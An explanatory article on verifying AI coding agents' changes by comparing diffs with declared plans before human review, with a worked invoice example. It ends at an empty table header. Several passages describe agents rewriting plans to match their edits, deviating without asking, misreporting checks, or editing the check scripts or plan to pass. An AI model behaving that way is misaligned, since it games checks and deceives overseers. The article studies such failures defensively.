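# Two-stage verification of AI-generated code changes: automated checks, then human review of the plan

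## What is two-stage verification, and how does one change pass through it?

Two-stage verification is a procedure for deciding whether to accept a code change made by an AI system. The AI system submits the change with a written plan that sets out what the change does and how to prove that it works. In the automated stage, programs check whether the change matches the plan and passes its tests. In the human stage, a person judges whether the plan was right and whether the result is what people wanted. No published standard appears to define the procedure, but several tools and workflows use all or part of it under various names.

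Coding agents now write code faster than people can read it, and *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes verification as the new limit on the speed of software development. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) concludes that human control has to move from the code to the evidence about it.

### How a change enters a codebase

A software project keeps its files in a repository, which also stores every earlier version of them. Each saved version is called a commit. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. Earlier coding assistants mostly offered single suggestions to a programmer, whereas an agent may work through many files before anyone checks its work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, in which 31% of developers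 reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up survey from April 2026, in which 59% did.

The agent usually works on a separate copy of the project. When it finishes, version-control software compares the copy with the commit the agent started from (the base commit) and produces a diff, an exact record of the lines and files added, changed or removed. *Harness Handbook* (2026), which covers edits to the software that connects a language model to its tools, treats the diff as the factual record of what changed, as opposed to what anyone had planned to change.

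The record covers only the files in the repository, though. A command that the agent ran while making the change may have deleted data, and a file that it read may have exposed a password. Wu and colleagues point out that neither effect need leave a trace in the resulting code. Two-stage verification checks the code change, so other safeguards have to cover such actions.

The author proposes merging the diff into the main version of the code by opening a pull request, which has a page where colleagues can read the diff, comment on it and approve it. Pull requests are a fairly recent form of code review. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) trace code review from the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which trained moderators led small teams through the code in face-to-face meetings, to the open-source projects that sent changes round by mailing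 list, and then to GitHub, the code-hosting site whose launch in 2008 made pull requests popular.

Over the same years, projects adopted continuous integration, a service that builds the software and runs its tests automatically whenever someone uploads a new commit. Kamalı and colleagues report that over 90% of the GitHub projects in one analysis had set it up. Many teams also required builds and tests to pass before a person began the review, so reviewers could skip trivial failures and concentrate on design and architecture. Running automated checks before human review therefore predates coding agents by years. Two-stage verification changes what each step works with. The automated stage now has a plan to compare the change with, and the reviewer reads that plan instead of most of the code.

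The merge gate is the set of conditions a change must meet before it enters the main version. These commonly include passing checks and an approval from somebody other than the author. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, gives the times for one change of 1,325 lines across 56 files, built by agent sessions. An engineer approved its latest version at 17:51:59. The required check started on that version at 18:06:05 and took 25 seconds, and the change merged 14 seconds after the check ended. The human approval came before the automated check, but the gate still worked as its designers intended because both conditions held when the change merged. Running the automated stage first saves reviewers from studying a plan that the diff turns out not to follow.

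A gate also needs a rule for doubtful cases. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) describes a strict one for changes to configuration files. The agent only proposes a new value for a setting. A conventional program then writes the edit into the file, and a human reviews the pull request, which the agent cannot merge. If the program can't find the setting, or finds more than one candidate, it makes no edit. Engineers call this failing closed, which means blocking any change that the check can't confirm is allowed.

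### What the plan adds

A declared plan is the agent's written statement of what it will change or has changed, why, and how to prove the result. It is stricter than an ordinary pull request description because at least part of it must be precise enough for a program to compare with the diff. A program can compare the diff with a list of files, but not with a statement like "Improves the invoice export". In the system that *Harness Handbook* describes, each entry in the declaration names a target file and one of three actions (modify, add or remove). A rename counts as one removal and one addition. The declaration serves only to check whether execution followed the plan.

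A conformance check compares the diff with the plan. Any edit in the diff that the plan does not cover is an undeclared change. The plan also names the acceptance tests, which count as proof that the change does what the requester asked for.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers divided the question "is this software right?" in two long before AI-generated code. The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, and textbooks still repeat his definitions. As reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is the question "am I building the right product?" Verification checks whether the product satisfies the customer's intent, while validation checks whether the engineers understood that intent.

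Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish verification, which checks whether two descriptions are consistent with each other, from validation, which compares a description or a running system with actual needs. They add that "specification" and "implementation" are roles, not particular documents. A detailed design is the implementation when an engineer checks it against an overall design, and the specification when the engineer later checks the source code against it. So a declared plan can serve as the specification, with the diff as its implementation.

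Two-stage verification fits this scheme closely, although only its automated stage is verification. That stage compares the diff with the plan and the behaviour of the code with the tests. The human stage is validation. Plan review compares the plan with what people need, and outcome review does the same for the working result. Pezzè and Young also put validation at the two ends of a project, the overall specification and the final code. They hold that validation necessarily involves human judgement, which brings ambiguity and disagreement. A program can't compare a text with a need that nobody has written down.

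*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) carries the division over to agents that prove their programs correct mathematically. The property to prove has the form

$$\forall s, t.\quad \varphi(s) \land \langle P, s \rangle \longrightarrow^{*} \langle \text{done}, t \rangle \;\Longrightarrow\; \psi(s, t)$$

The implication means that whenever the program *P* starts in a state *s* that meets the condition φ and ends in a state *t*, *s* and *t* together meet the condition ψ. Verification establishes that the implication holds. Validation checks whether φ and ψ express what the requester meant, which a proof of the implication cannot establish. For example, if the task is to sort any list of numbers but the agent chooses "the list has exactly one entry" for φ, a program that does nothing provably satisfies the specification. According to the paper, when an agent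 produces its own specification, a successful proof is useful only in combination with evidence about that specification.

Most coding agents don't produce mathematical proofs, but the same difficulty arises with ordinary plans and tests. In the typical workflow that *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes, one agent writes the code and the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the change is ready. If that agent has misread the request, it may well repeat the mistake in the plan, the code and the tests, so that all three agree.

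### When a plan can stand in for a diff

The procedure saves reading only if a person can review the plan instead of the diff and let that judgement count for the code. The plan contains what the agent has declared, which may differ from the actual change. A reviewer can therefore infer from a sound plan that the code is acceptable only if something else has established that the two match.

Confirming that the diff matches the plan requires a check that runs separately from the agent and takes little human attention. The agent's own assurance would be just another claim, and a reviewer who compared the whole diff with the plan would save no work and have an extra document to read. Even with a separate check, the reviewer's approval covers only what the plan specifies. If the plan lists files but doesn't describe behaviour, a perfect match shows only which files the agent touched, and the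 reviewer has to judge the behaviour from the tests and from trying the result.

Pezzè and Young give an older example of the same division of labour, in which every significant technical term in a requirements document must have a glossary entry. No program can reliably decide which terms are significant, and a person who searches the whole document for missing entries will get bored and make mistakes. So people mark the significant terms with a particular text style, and a program confirms that every marked term has an entry. The marks also make people's judgements easier to inspect. However, a term that nobody marked passes the automatic check, and the same limitation applies equally to plans.

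Developers do encounter the kinds of faults this division is meant to catch. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, who reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach, or changed more than they had requested. A person reading the plan may notice a misunderstanding or a poor approach, while finding excess changes requires comparing the plan with the diff. The respondents were not a representative sample, so the survey is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

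### The two orders in use

In some workflows, the agent writes the plan after the code and submits it with the diff. Once the automated checks pass, a person reads the plan and tries out the result. This fits easily into existing pull-request practice, where the description arrives with the finished code, and the agent can describe what it did without having to predict anything. But the agent can also make the plan match the diff by listing whatever the diff contains. An unwanted edit then becomes a declared edit and passes the conformance check, so the person reading the plan has to catch it. If they object, the work may have to start again because the code is already written.

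Other workflows put the plan first. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson on the company's own coding agent, has the agent read the codebase and draft a plan while it is unable to edit any file. An engineer questions and corrects the draft, the approved version goes into the repository as a file named plan.md, and a later review compares the eventual diff with it. In the older practice, as the lesson describes it, the details of a change stayed in an engineer's head and the first thing a reviewer saw was the finished diff, by which time rework was slow. With the plan approved first, a change of course means editing a document. The human stage now comes in two sittings, plan review before any code exists and outcome review after the automated stage. (The lesson is instruction, and offers no measurements of how well the method works.)

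As agents work, they discover things the approved plan did not predict, such as a function that lives in another file or a test that breaks. The plan then needs an amendment, a recorded revision made after work has begun. Anthropic tells engineers to update the plan in the same commit as the departure from it. If nobody looks at the amendment, the agent is once again fitting the plan to the code, and the early approval covers a plan that no longer applies.

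The comparison can also happen earlier, before edits are written. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for several agents working on one codebase. Each agent records its intended changes, tied to an exact base commit, before it writes anything. A program then checks every attempted edit against that record and blocks undeclared ones before they reach a file. In a small trial on six pairs of tasks, two runs ended in such a block. Nikolaev treats the trial as a test of whether the mechanism works, and considers it too small for comparisons with other methods. The system is meant to keep agents from interfering with each other, and a program can accept a declaration without human approval, so someone would still need to judge the plan.

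### A constructed example: exporting invoices

In this invented example, a company runs a website where customers can view their invoices, and somebody asks for a way for customers to download them as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. A coding agent takes the task, using the current version of the code as its base commit. The table shows the agent's declared plan beside the diff it submits.

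| Path | Purpose | Declared plan | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| routes/invoices.py | answers web requests about invoices | edit | edited |
| export/csv.py | builds the CSV file | new file | new file |
| tests/test_csv.py | tests the export | new file | new file |
| docs/api.md | documentation for programmers | edit | untouched |
| auth/ | login and access control | no change | auth/session.py edited |

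If the company had approved the plan before coding, a person would have agreed to the third column before the fourth existed. If the agent had declared the plan with the finished change, the company would have received both columns together, and the agent could easily have made them match. In either order, the automated stage compares the two columns and runs the tests, and in the human stage a person judges the plan and tries the download button.

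The missing edit to docs/api.md is a mismatch, though one that is cheap to put right. Three other faults are more serious.

**Fault A** is the undeclared edit to auth/session.py, a file that handles customers' login sessions. The plan ruled out any change in auth/. The edit might be harmless cleanup, or it might make login less secure for every customer.

**Fault B** is in the plan, which omits the rule that customers may export only their own invoices. The requester probably thought this too obvious to mention. Code that follows the plan exactly could still give one customer another customer's invoices.

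**Fault C** is a rounding error in export/csv.py that makes some amounts in the downloaded file wrong by a cent. The plan lists export/csv.py and is sound on this point, but no test covers the affected amounts.

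## What must a declared plan contain to be checkable?

A program can check a plan entry only if the entry names something to look up in the diff or a command to run. The requester's goal rarely takes either form, so a useful plan needs some entries for the program and others for the human reviewer.

### What a program can check in each part

The table goes through the usual parts of a plan, with entries that the agent in the invoice example might have written.

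| Part | Invoice example | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | customers can download invoices as CSV | that the plan contains a goal | whether people want this, and what is missing |
| Files and operations | edit routes/invoices.py, add export/csv.py | whether the diff contains these edits and no others | whether the change belongs in these files |
| Things that must not change | no edits in auth/ | whether the diff touches auth/ | whether the exclusions cover what matters |
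| Order of work | build the file first, then the button | whether a step relies on a later one | whether it is safe to stop halfway |
| Acceptance tests | tests/test_csv.py passes | whether the tests run and pass | whether passing would prove the goal |
| Assumptions | the database stores amounts in cents | facts recorded in the repository | choices about the product |
| Risks | very large exports may time out | whether a promised safeguard passes its test | whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
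| Rejected alternatives | building the file in the browser | nothing | whether the reasons hold |

A goal becomes partly checkable once its author states what to measure and how to measure it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 open-source projects that practise spec-driven development, in which people and agents write a specification, and usually a plan and a task list, before the agent writes code. One project set a target of at least 80% for test coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) and supplied a command that fails below that figure. Another set a limit of 5 seconds for answers on networks of up to 500 devices. Without the device limit, it would be unclear whether a slow answer on a larger network counts as a failure. If an invoice plan promised a file of 1,000 invoices within ten seconds, a program could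 time the download, but a person would have to decide whether ten seconds is good enough.

The list of files and operations is the part of a plan best suited to automated checking. Before any code is written, a program can confirm that the base commit contains every file the plan would edit and none of the files it would add. This catches a known weakness of language models. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* warns of polished plans that refer to imagined files and nonexistent programming interfaces. His team at Salesforce, a business-software company, requires each plan to cite evidence from the repository. A plan can pass the file check and still be a poor choice. If the invoice repository already had code for building CSV files, for example, a plan to add export/csv.py would pass but leave the company with two versions to maintain.

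A program can easily check an exclusion that names a path, such as "no edits in auth/". If every unlisted file is already off limits, the program doesn't need this exclusion unless an entry in the file list is so broad that it covers auth/ by mistake. The exclusion also shows the reader that someone considered the login code. An exclusion about behaviour, such as "existing logins keep working", needs a test, because an edit outside auth/ could also break logins.

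A diff shows the final state of the files, and the order in which the agent changed them is recorded only if it commits after each step. A program can still check the plan itself for ordering errors, such as a step that uses a file created in a later step.

Each acceptance test needs an exact command and a link to the criterion it is supposed to prove. Pandey's team confirms that the new tests fail for the expected reason before the agent writes the implementation. It also keeps a compliance matrix, a table that maps every success criterion to code and tests, so a criterion with no test shows up as a gap. The matrix would not have helped with Fault B in the invoice example, because the plan left out the rule about whose invoices a customer may export, and the matrix would have had no row for it.

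Pandey separates assumptions that can be checked in the code, the documentation or the project's history, such as which utility already performs an operation, from those that require judgment because the answer isn't recorded there. The first version of his team's workflow sent nearly every open question to an engineer, who then had to search the codebase for the agents. After the team made this distinction, only one question in a trial feature reached a person. The feature let users detach a property from its data source, and someone had to decide whether detaching should clear the whole value or keep its fixed part. The decision contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and the tests before implementation continued.

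Some of the projects that Claudino and colleagues examined mark open decisions with a fixed label, "NEEDS CLARIFICATION". A program can search for this label and reject any plan that still contains it, but it can't find a decision that the agent made without noticing.

The plan includes risks and rejected alternatives for the human reader. A program can test a safeguard once somebody has turned the risk into a requirement, but it can't detect that a risk is missing. Rejected alternatives don't appear in the diff and are easy to lose. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. None described a tool that presents design alternatives or records rejected ones.

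### Three formats

Anthropic's plan.md is ordinary text. The company's sample, for a page where customers can look up the status of their claims, has four headings:

- **Files that change** names three files and marks one as new.
- **Order of work** starts with the server's side of the feature, behind the existing login, and ends with a link in the site's navigation.
- **Risks** notes that an underlying service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the page has to keep copies of recent answers.
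- **Proof** names a test file that covers the four states a claim can be in, and requires a screenshot to match an approved design.

A program could extract the three paths and run the test file. Checking the screenshot requires a person, or an image comparison with a tolerance that a person has chosen. The sample has no exclusions, base commit, or place for rejected alternatives. Anthropic tells engineers to ask which options Claude decided against, but the answer is lost unless somebody adds it to the file. The company considers a plan finished when an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. No simple program can apply this demanding test of completeness.

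Nikolaev's Claim Plane, which coordinates several agents on one codebase, uses a data record that a program reads. He calls it a ChangeIntent and writes it as a tuple, an ordered list of fields:

$$I = (\mathit{id}, \mathit{task}, \mathit{owner}, b, O_c, O_a, D, P, T, M, l)$$

| Field | Meaning | Possible entry for the invoice change |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | identifier of this intent | invoice-export-1 |
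| *task* | the assigned work | add a CSV download |
| *owner* | the worker responsible | agent 3 |
| *b* | exact base commit | the commit's identifier |
| *O_c* | committed operations | write routes/invoices.py and export/csv.py |
| *O_a* | contingent operations | write a shared helper that formats currency |
| *D* | dependencies on other work | another agent's change to invoice records |
| *P* | preserve policies, which protect existing things | leave auth/ as it is |
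| *T* | acceptance commands or test evidence | run tests/test_csv.py |
| *M* | metadata | link to the original request |
| *l* | lease, a claim that holds only while the worker is active | thirty minutes, renewable |

The base commit, *b*, identifies the version of the code that the other fields refer to. Suppose a plan cites "lines 40 to 52 of routes/invoices.py" and a colleague moves the invoice page to another file overnight. The plan may read as well as before but describe code that is no longer there. If the plan records *b*, a program can at least detect that the main version has changed since that commit.

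Each operation pairs a type of access with a target. Types of access include reading, writing, extending, deleting and renaming. Targets include files, ranges of lines, named functions, web addresses and configuration settings. Permission to write a file does not include permission to delete or rename it. Extending means only appending, so an agent with permission to extend docs/api.md could add a section on the CSV export but not rewrite the rest.

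Nikolaev's most distinctive choice is to split operations into committed and contingent ones. A committed operation is one the agent expects to carry out, and it gives the agent permission to write from the start. A contingent operation is one the agent might need. It gives no permission to write until the agent attempts the edit and the control program checks again for conflicts with other agents' work, then promotes the operation to committed. The agent can therefore admit uncertainty in advance without claiming everything it might touch. The tuple has no field for risks or rejected alternatives, which the control program would not use.

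*Harness Handbook* describes the smallest of the three formats. For each edit, the planner writes an edit block with the target file, an excerpt of the current code and the intended change. Where useful, it also names the function or region. The separate declaration keeps only the location and the action. *Harness Handbook* collects these declarations in three sets, which for the invoice plan would be:

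$$
\begin{aligned}
\Gamma_{\text{modify}} &= \{\text{routes/invoices.py},\ \text{docs/api.md}\}\\
\Gamma_{\text{add}} &= \{\text{export/csv.py},\ \text{tests/test\_csv.py}\}\\
\Gamma_{\text{remove}} &= \varnothing
\end{aligned}
$$

A program can compare these sets against a diff almost directly, but any change to routes/invoices.py fits the declaration, including one that deletes the check on who owns an invoice. The sets don't include tests, exclusions or the change's purpose, so a reviewer would have to find those elsewhere. Other formats could also include the excerpt used in the edit block. If the quoted code no longer appears in the file, the plan is out of date.

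Some systems put what the automated checks need and what the human reviewer needs into one plan. In *AgentX* (2026), agents that improve industrial recommender systems list which files may change, which checks must pass before submission, and which feature switch controls the new behaviour. A feature switch lets a team turn the behaviour off without removing the code. In *OSFoundry* (2026), where agents build operating systems, the plan states the goals, non-goals and permitted scope, and ties its success criteria to observable evidence.

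### How much should each entry cover?

In all of these formats, the writer decides how broad an entry is, and that choice determines how much a passed check is worth. Let *S* be the set of places that the plan permits the agent to edit, and *E* the set of places that the diff touches. The check for undeclared changes passes when

$$E \subseteq S$$

The larger *S* is, the more diffs pass. If *S* is the whole repository, every diff does.

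Suppose the invoice agent declares that it may edit the whole auth/ directory, because a download page has to know who is logged in. Fault A, the edit to auth/session.py, now falls within the plan, so the check passes. A person reading the plan sees only "auth/" and can't tell which file will change or why. Broad entries also hide omissions. In the example, the agent promised to edit docs/api.md, so a program could report that the edit was missing. If the plan had said only "may edit docs/", the program would have had no missing edit to report, because the plan would have allowed changes in that directory without requiring any.

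Very narrow entries, by contrast, can block necessary edits. Suppose the plan permits changes only to lines 40 to 52 of routes/invoices.py, where the download code belongs. That code has to use export/csv.py, which in Python requires an import statement, normally placed at the top of the file. The check would block a new import on line 3 because it is outside the permitted range, even though any programmer would expect it. Adding that line would also shift the permitted block to lines 41 to 53.

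Because line numbers shift as code is edited, Nikolaev translates each edit back to its position in the base commit. He rejects letting the program widen a range by a few lines to include edits that fall just outside it, because this would silently change what the plan authorises. Naming functions instead of line ranges avoids some of these problems, since a function keeps its name when its lines move. However, import statements usually sit outside any function, so the plan would still need a rule that allows imports in the files it lists.

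Contingent operations partly solve this problem. The agent could declare auth/ as contingent, and when it tried to edit auth/session.py, Claim Plane would promote that one file and leave the rest of the directory closed. The record would then show exactly what the agent used. But promotion depends on whether the edit conflicts with other declared work, and Fault A might not conflict with any, so somebody would have to review the promotions. A planner may also list everything that might come up. In Nikolaev's small trial, the planner came to add many contingent regions, which he says reduces undeclared edits but can make the declared regions less precise.

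For most changes, the plan should probably list each file with a named operation, plus a short list of contingent changes with a reason for each. Line ranges are worth adding when the edit is tiny and a stray one would do serious harm, as when changing one price in a configuration file.

### Intent mixed with implementation detail

A plan that names files contains implementation detail by design. Studies of spec-driven development find the same detail in specifications, which are supposed to record what people want. Agarwal and colleagues collected specification files from 266 active public repositories and used a language model to assess a sample of 1,000. Nearly all contained requirements. An estimated 77.6% also described how to build the software, and in 58.2% that material filled a section or more. Of the files with implementation detail, 75% named classes, functions, file paths, data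 structures or library versions.

The interviews suggest that this is because users of the tools added detail where they did not trust the agent to manage a task, or where it lacked knowledge it couldn't infer, such as the company's internal interfaces. Most of the tool makers preferred to keep such detail out, and two of the most widely used tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, tell users to put it in a separate design or plan file. A language model estimated the percentages and may have mislabelled some files. OpenSpec alone accounted for 78.4% of the files in the repositories.

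Mixing intent and implementation details in one document is a problem for two-stage verification because they last for different lengths of time and serve different readers. "Customers may export only their own invoices" should stay true for years, whereas "edit routes/invoices.py" applies only to one change to one base commit. When programmers later reorganise the code, the file names go out of date even though the intended behaviour has not changed. A mixed document also makes the reviewer pick out the rules from among the file names. Most tool users in the interviews read specifications only in part or had other agents review them, so they could easily overlook a missing rule like the one in Fault B. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a lasting document for intent, with implementation sections that the tool marks as belonging to one change. In a two-stage process, the program would then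 read mainly the implementation sections and the person mainly the intent.

Claudino and colleagues point out that a technical constraint can be a requirement. For example, if the company's customers import their invoices into a particular accounting program, the column layout of the CSV file belongs with the intent.

It is harder to say whether better specifications lead to better software. Claudino and colleagues scored each project from 0 to 30, using criteria drawn from an international requirements standard and the guidance of existing tools. In the top third, a median of 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. An automated analyser found nearly the same median density of bugs in both groups. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so larger or better organised teams may account for part of the difference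 in bug-fix rates. The researchers treat these associations as hypotheses to test. The bug-fix figures also depend on how projects word their commit messages, because the study counted only commits whose messages began with a term such as "fix".

### Defects in real plans

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, counted the problems an automated reviewer flagged in the documents that precede an agent's work. Their workflow produces a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, in that order, and the user approves each one before the next stage begins. The plan contains a map of the files, a list of side effects and a way to verify every step. A separate reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects for its stage. It labels each finding as blocking, serious or an observation, and the workflow calls for every blocking finding to be fixed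 before the user receives the document.

The surviving records contain 111 reports on 20 documents, with 508 findings, 75 of them blocking. The first review produced a blocking finding for 15 of the 20 documents, including all four specifications, all four task lists and three of the four plans. The most common complaints were technical claims that the specification did not back with a confirmed source (15 citations), subjective acceptance criteria (11), and verifications that nobody could run as written (9). In the plans, the reviewer objected most often to steps without any verification. It also found steps in an impossible order and specification criteria that no step covered.

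These are the reviewer's claims. Abdo and Brom had no independent record of the true defects, so they cannot say how many findings were right or how many defects the reviewer missed. Only five of the 111 reports listed no defects, although the reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the normal result. Either poor documents or an overzealous reviewer would explain that. The fixed lists also influenced which kinds of defect the reviewer could find. All four projects with surviving reports produced documents (two technical books, a research dossier and the paper itself), so the counts are weak evidence about plans for software.

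The categories also apply to code. In the invoice plan, an unproved claim might be that the database stores every amount in cents, which the agent could confirm by opening the file that defines the table. A subjective criterion might be that the download "feels quick", which a person would have to replace with a number. A verification that cannot run might be a command that calls tests/csv_test.py when the plan adds tests/test_csv.py. A program can catch this mistake before the agent writes any code by checking that each path in a command either exists at the base commit or is listed among the files to add.

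## How do automated checks compare a change with its plan?

A conformance check takes two lists of edits, one from the plan and one from the diff, and looks for entries that appear in only one of them. Let *P* be the set of operations that the plan declares and *D* the set of operations in the diff, where an operation is a kind of edit together with the file it applies to. The check subtracts each set from the other:

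$$
\begin{aligned}
D \setminus P &= \text{undeclared changes}\\
P \setminus D &= \text{undone work}
\end{aligned}
$$

Undone work is what the agent listed and didn't do. In the invoice example, the sets are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P = \{&\text{edit routes/invoices.py},\ \text{add export/csv.py},\\
&\text{add tests/test\_csv.py},\ \text{edit docs/api.md}\}\\
D = \{&\text{edit routes/invoices.py},\ \text{add export/csv.py},\\
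&\text{add tests/test\_csv.py},\ \text{edit auth/session.py}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Three operations appear in both sets and cancel out, which leaves:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D \setminus P &= \{\text{edit auth/session.py}\}\\
P \setminus D &= \{\text{edit docs/api.md}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The check has found Fault A and the missing documentation without any information about login sessions, and it gives the same result every time it runs. But it can't determine whether the edit to auth/session.py is cleanup or a security hole, so it can only block the change until the agent removes the edit or somebody approves it. It misses the other two faults because the rounding error (Fault C) is inside export/csv.py, which both sets contain, and the missing rule about whose invoices a customer may export (Fault B) isn't an operation.

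Plans with broad entries, such as "may edit docs/", need a looser comparison. The program checks whether each operation in the diff falls under some entry in the plan. If the diff lacks an edit that the plan promised, the program counts that edit as undone work, but it does not count unused permissions.

Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, applies the same two-way comparison to dependencies between the parts of a program. Each part has a specification file that lists the other parts it may use, and an automated check reads the code's import statements to see which ones it does use. An undeclared dependency blocks the merge, while a declared dependency that the code never uses only produces a warning. Grabowski traces the idea to Murphy and Notkin's Reflexion Models, an older technique for comparing an intended architecture with the actual code. Checking dependencies can find problems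 that a comparison of files would miss. If the invoice agent made routes/invoices.py call the company's payment code, the list of edited files would still match the plan, but the code would have a dependency that the plan doesn't include.

### Details that decide whether the check works

The sets have to record the kind of operation as well as the path. If they held only paths, deleting routes/invoices.py would match a plan to edit it. Renames need a fixed convention because Git doesn't store them. It infers a rename when a removed file and an added file have similar contents, so the same change can appear as one operation or two depending on the settings. *Harness Handbook* avoids this ambiguity by counting every rename as a removal and an addition. Nikolaev's Claim Plane also requires the plan to include a renamed file's destination. Otherwise, permission to rename export/csv.py would let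 the agent move it anywhere, including into auth/.

When a plan permits changes only to certain lines, Nikolaev translates edits back to the base commit to account for shifting line numbers. If a permitted import has pushed lines 40 to 52 of routes/invoices.py down by one, an edit to line 53 counts as an edit to the old line 52. A newly inserted line has no old position, so the program assigns it to a neighbouring line. If the agent replaces a block with one of a different length, the program counts the whole old block as changed, so it may reject an edit that was mostly inside the permitted range.

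Rules about the content of changed lines can flag code that was already there. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents keep to constraints, warns rule writers about this. A diff shows a modified line in full, once as deleted and once as added. If a rule forbids new calls to a certain login function, and an agent fixes a typo in a comment on a line that already contains such a call, a text search of the added lines would report a violation.

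Running the tests can also create or change files. Python, for example, saves compiled copies of the modules it imports. Projects usually tell Git to ignore these, so a check on the diff misses them, while a check that compares the contents of the whole folder reports them as undeclared. A check on the diff also misses any other new file that matches the ignore list, so the plan should have to declare any edit to that list.

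In long tasks, the starting point of the comparison matters too. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, agents carry out tasks in blocks, and after each block a check compares the folder with its state at the start of the round. With $D_{0,k}$ for everything that has changed between the start and the end of block *k*, and $P_i$ for the files that block *i* declared, the check passes if

$$D_{0,k} \subseteq P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_k$$

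Suppose block 1 of the invoice work declares routes/invoices.py, and block 3 declares only docs/api.md but changes routes/invoices.py again. The check passes because block 1 already declared that file. Comparing the end of block 2 with the end of block 3 would catch the extra edit, but this requires saving the folder's state after each block. A check on a finished pull request has the same weakness because it compares one final diff with one complete plan.

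Finally, if the plan has been amended, the check should use the last version accepted by someone with the authority to do so. Using the original would block changes based on any legitimate discovery, and the agent could write its latest version to fit any edit. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a program that keeps an accepted version of every specification and compares the agent's revisions with it. The program accepts minor revisions itself once the other checks pass, and lists them for a person to read later. Consequential revisions, such as removing a function that other parts rely on, wait for a decision. Changes to acceptance criteria normally count as minor, which seems lenient because the process treats those criteria as proof.

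Grabowski's agents can also request a waiver from a rule. The waiver takes effect only after a person grants it with a named owner and an expiry date, and an expired waiver makes the gate fail. He added these channels because in an early run the agent deviated without asking and explained itself in prose that no gate checks.

### Instructions and controls

A team can instruct the agent to "compare your changes with plan.md before you finish", or it can run the comparison on a server the agent can't access. Both methods use the same set operations, but the agent can skip the comparison or misreport its result only in the first case.

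Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, divides frameworks for coding agents into three groups by how they enforce their rules. Some rely on instructions that the model may ignore. Others focus on a strong specification and plan, then largely trust the agent to follow them. Hartman's own framework, Consort, uses controls that the agent can't edit. An ordinary program selects the next step, people approve the work at set points, and the tests stay locked while the agent works on the code they check. A pass counts only when the test runner reports it, even if the agent says the tests passed. Hartman argues that this keeps agents honest, but he presents the claim that it leads to better code as a hypothesis for a planned experiment.

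Grabowski's program calls no model and can run as a commit hook, a small script that Git runs each time someone commits. Git lets users skip hooks on their own machines, so a team that depends on the check should run it again on the server before merging. The check's script, its settings and the accepted plan also need protection, because an agent that can edit any of them can make its change pass.

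Even a protected program may depend on information that the agent supplies. Madatha (2026) argues in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* that one unpredictable component is a poor control for another, and builds his rules from hashing, text matching, set arithmetic and a fixed sequence of phases. (Hashing reduces a file to a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do.) But the links from each requirement to its files and tests exist only if the agent runs a command to record them, and only a later audit can show that one is missing.

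### Claim Plane: blocking an edit before it happens

Nikolaev's Claim Plane makes the comparison before each write instead of waiting for a finished diff.

An agent first submits its ChangeIntent, the structured plan described earlier. A control program compares it with the plans of all the agents then at work and decides whether to admit it:

$$
\text{Admit}(I \mid \Gamma) \iff \big(\forall J \in \Gamma:\ \text{SafePair}(I, J)\big) \land \text{DAG}(\Gamma \cup \{I\})
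$$

Here *I* is the new plan and Γ is the set of plans already admitted. SafePair holds if two plans have no unresolved conflict, for instance because they write to different files or to separate line ranges in the same file. The DAG condition requires that the dependencies between plans don't form a cycle, in which each agent would be waiting for another. If two plans would write to the same place, the program makes the agents take turns or sends a plan back for revision. It treats any overlap it can't classify as a conflict.

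Once the program has admitted the plan, the agent doesn't write to files directly. It sends each edit to a broker, a trusted program that does the writing. For an edit *m*, the rule is:

$$
\text{execute}(m) \text{ only if } \text{Covers}(O_c, m) \lor \big[\text{Promotable}(O_a, m) \land \text{Admit}(\text{Promote}(I, m) \mid \Gamma)\big]
$$

The first condition applies to committed operations, $O_c$, and the second to contingent ones, $O_a$, which must first be promoted. Promotion repeats the admission test on the enlarged plan. If that test fails, the plan stays unchanged and the broker rejects the edit. It also rejects any edit that neither set covers. In the invoice example, an agent that hadn't declared anything in auth/ could not change auth/session.py.

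The broker also records the state of the files after every operation. If something else changes a file that Git doesn't ignore, the files no longer match the record and the next request fails. Nikolaev says these guarantees depend on all writes passing through the broker. If a coding tool offers no way to intercept writes, Claim Plane can only check the diff afterwards, which is a weaker safeguard.

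Nikolaev tested the system on tasks from CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add different features to the same codebase. A pair of tasks passes if both features work and the combined code passes its tests. He compared four policies. The first let both agents work in parallel without control, and the second always made them take turns. The third, static Claim Plane, treated everything in the plans as committed from the start. The fourth, dynamic Claim Plane, kept contingent operations separate until an agent needed them.

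| Policy | Six-pair trial: passed | Six-pair trial: agents took turns | Follow-up: passed | Follow-up: agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
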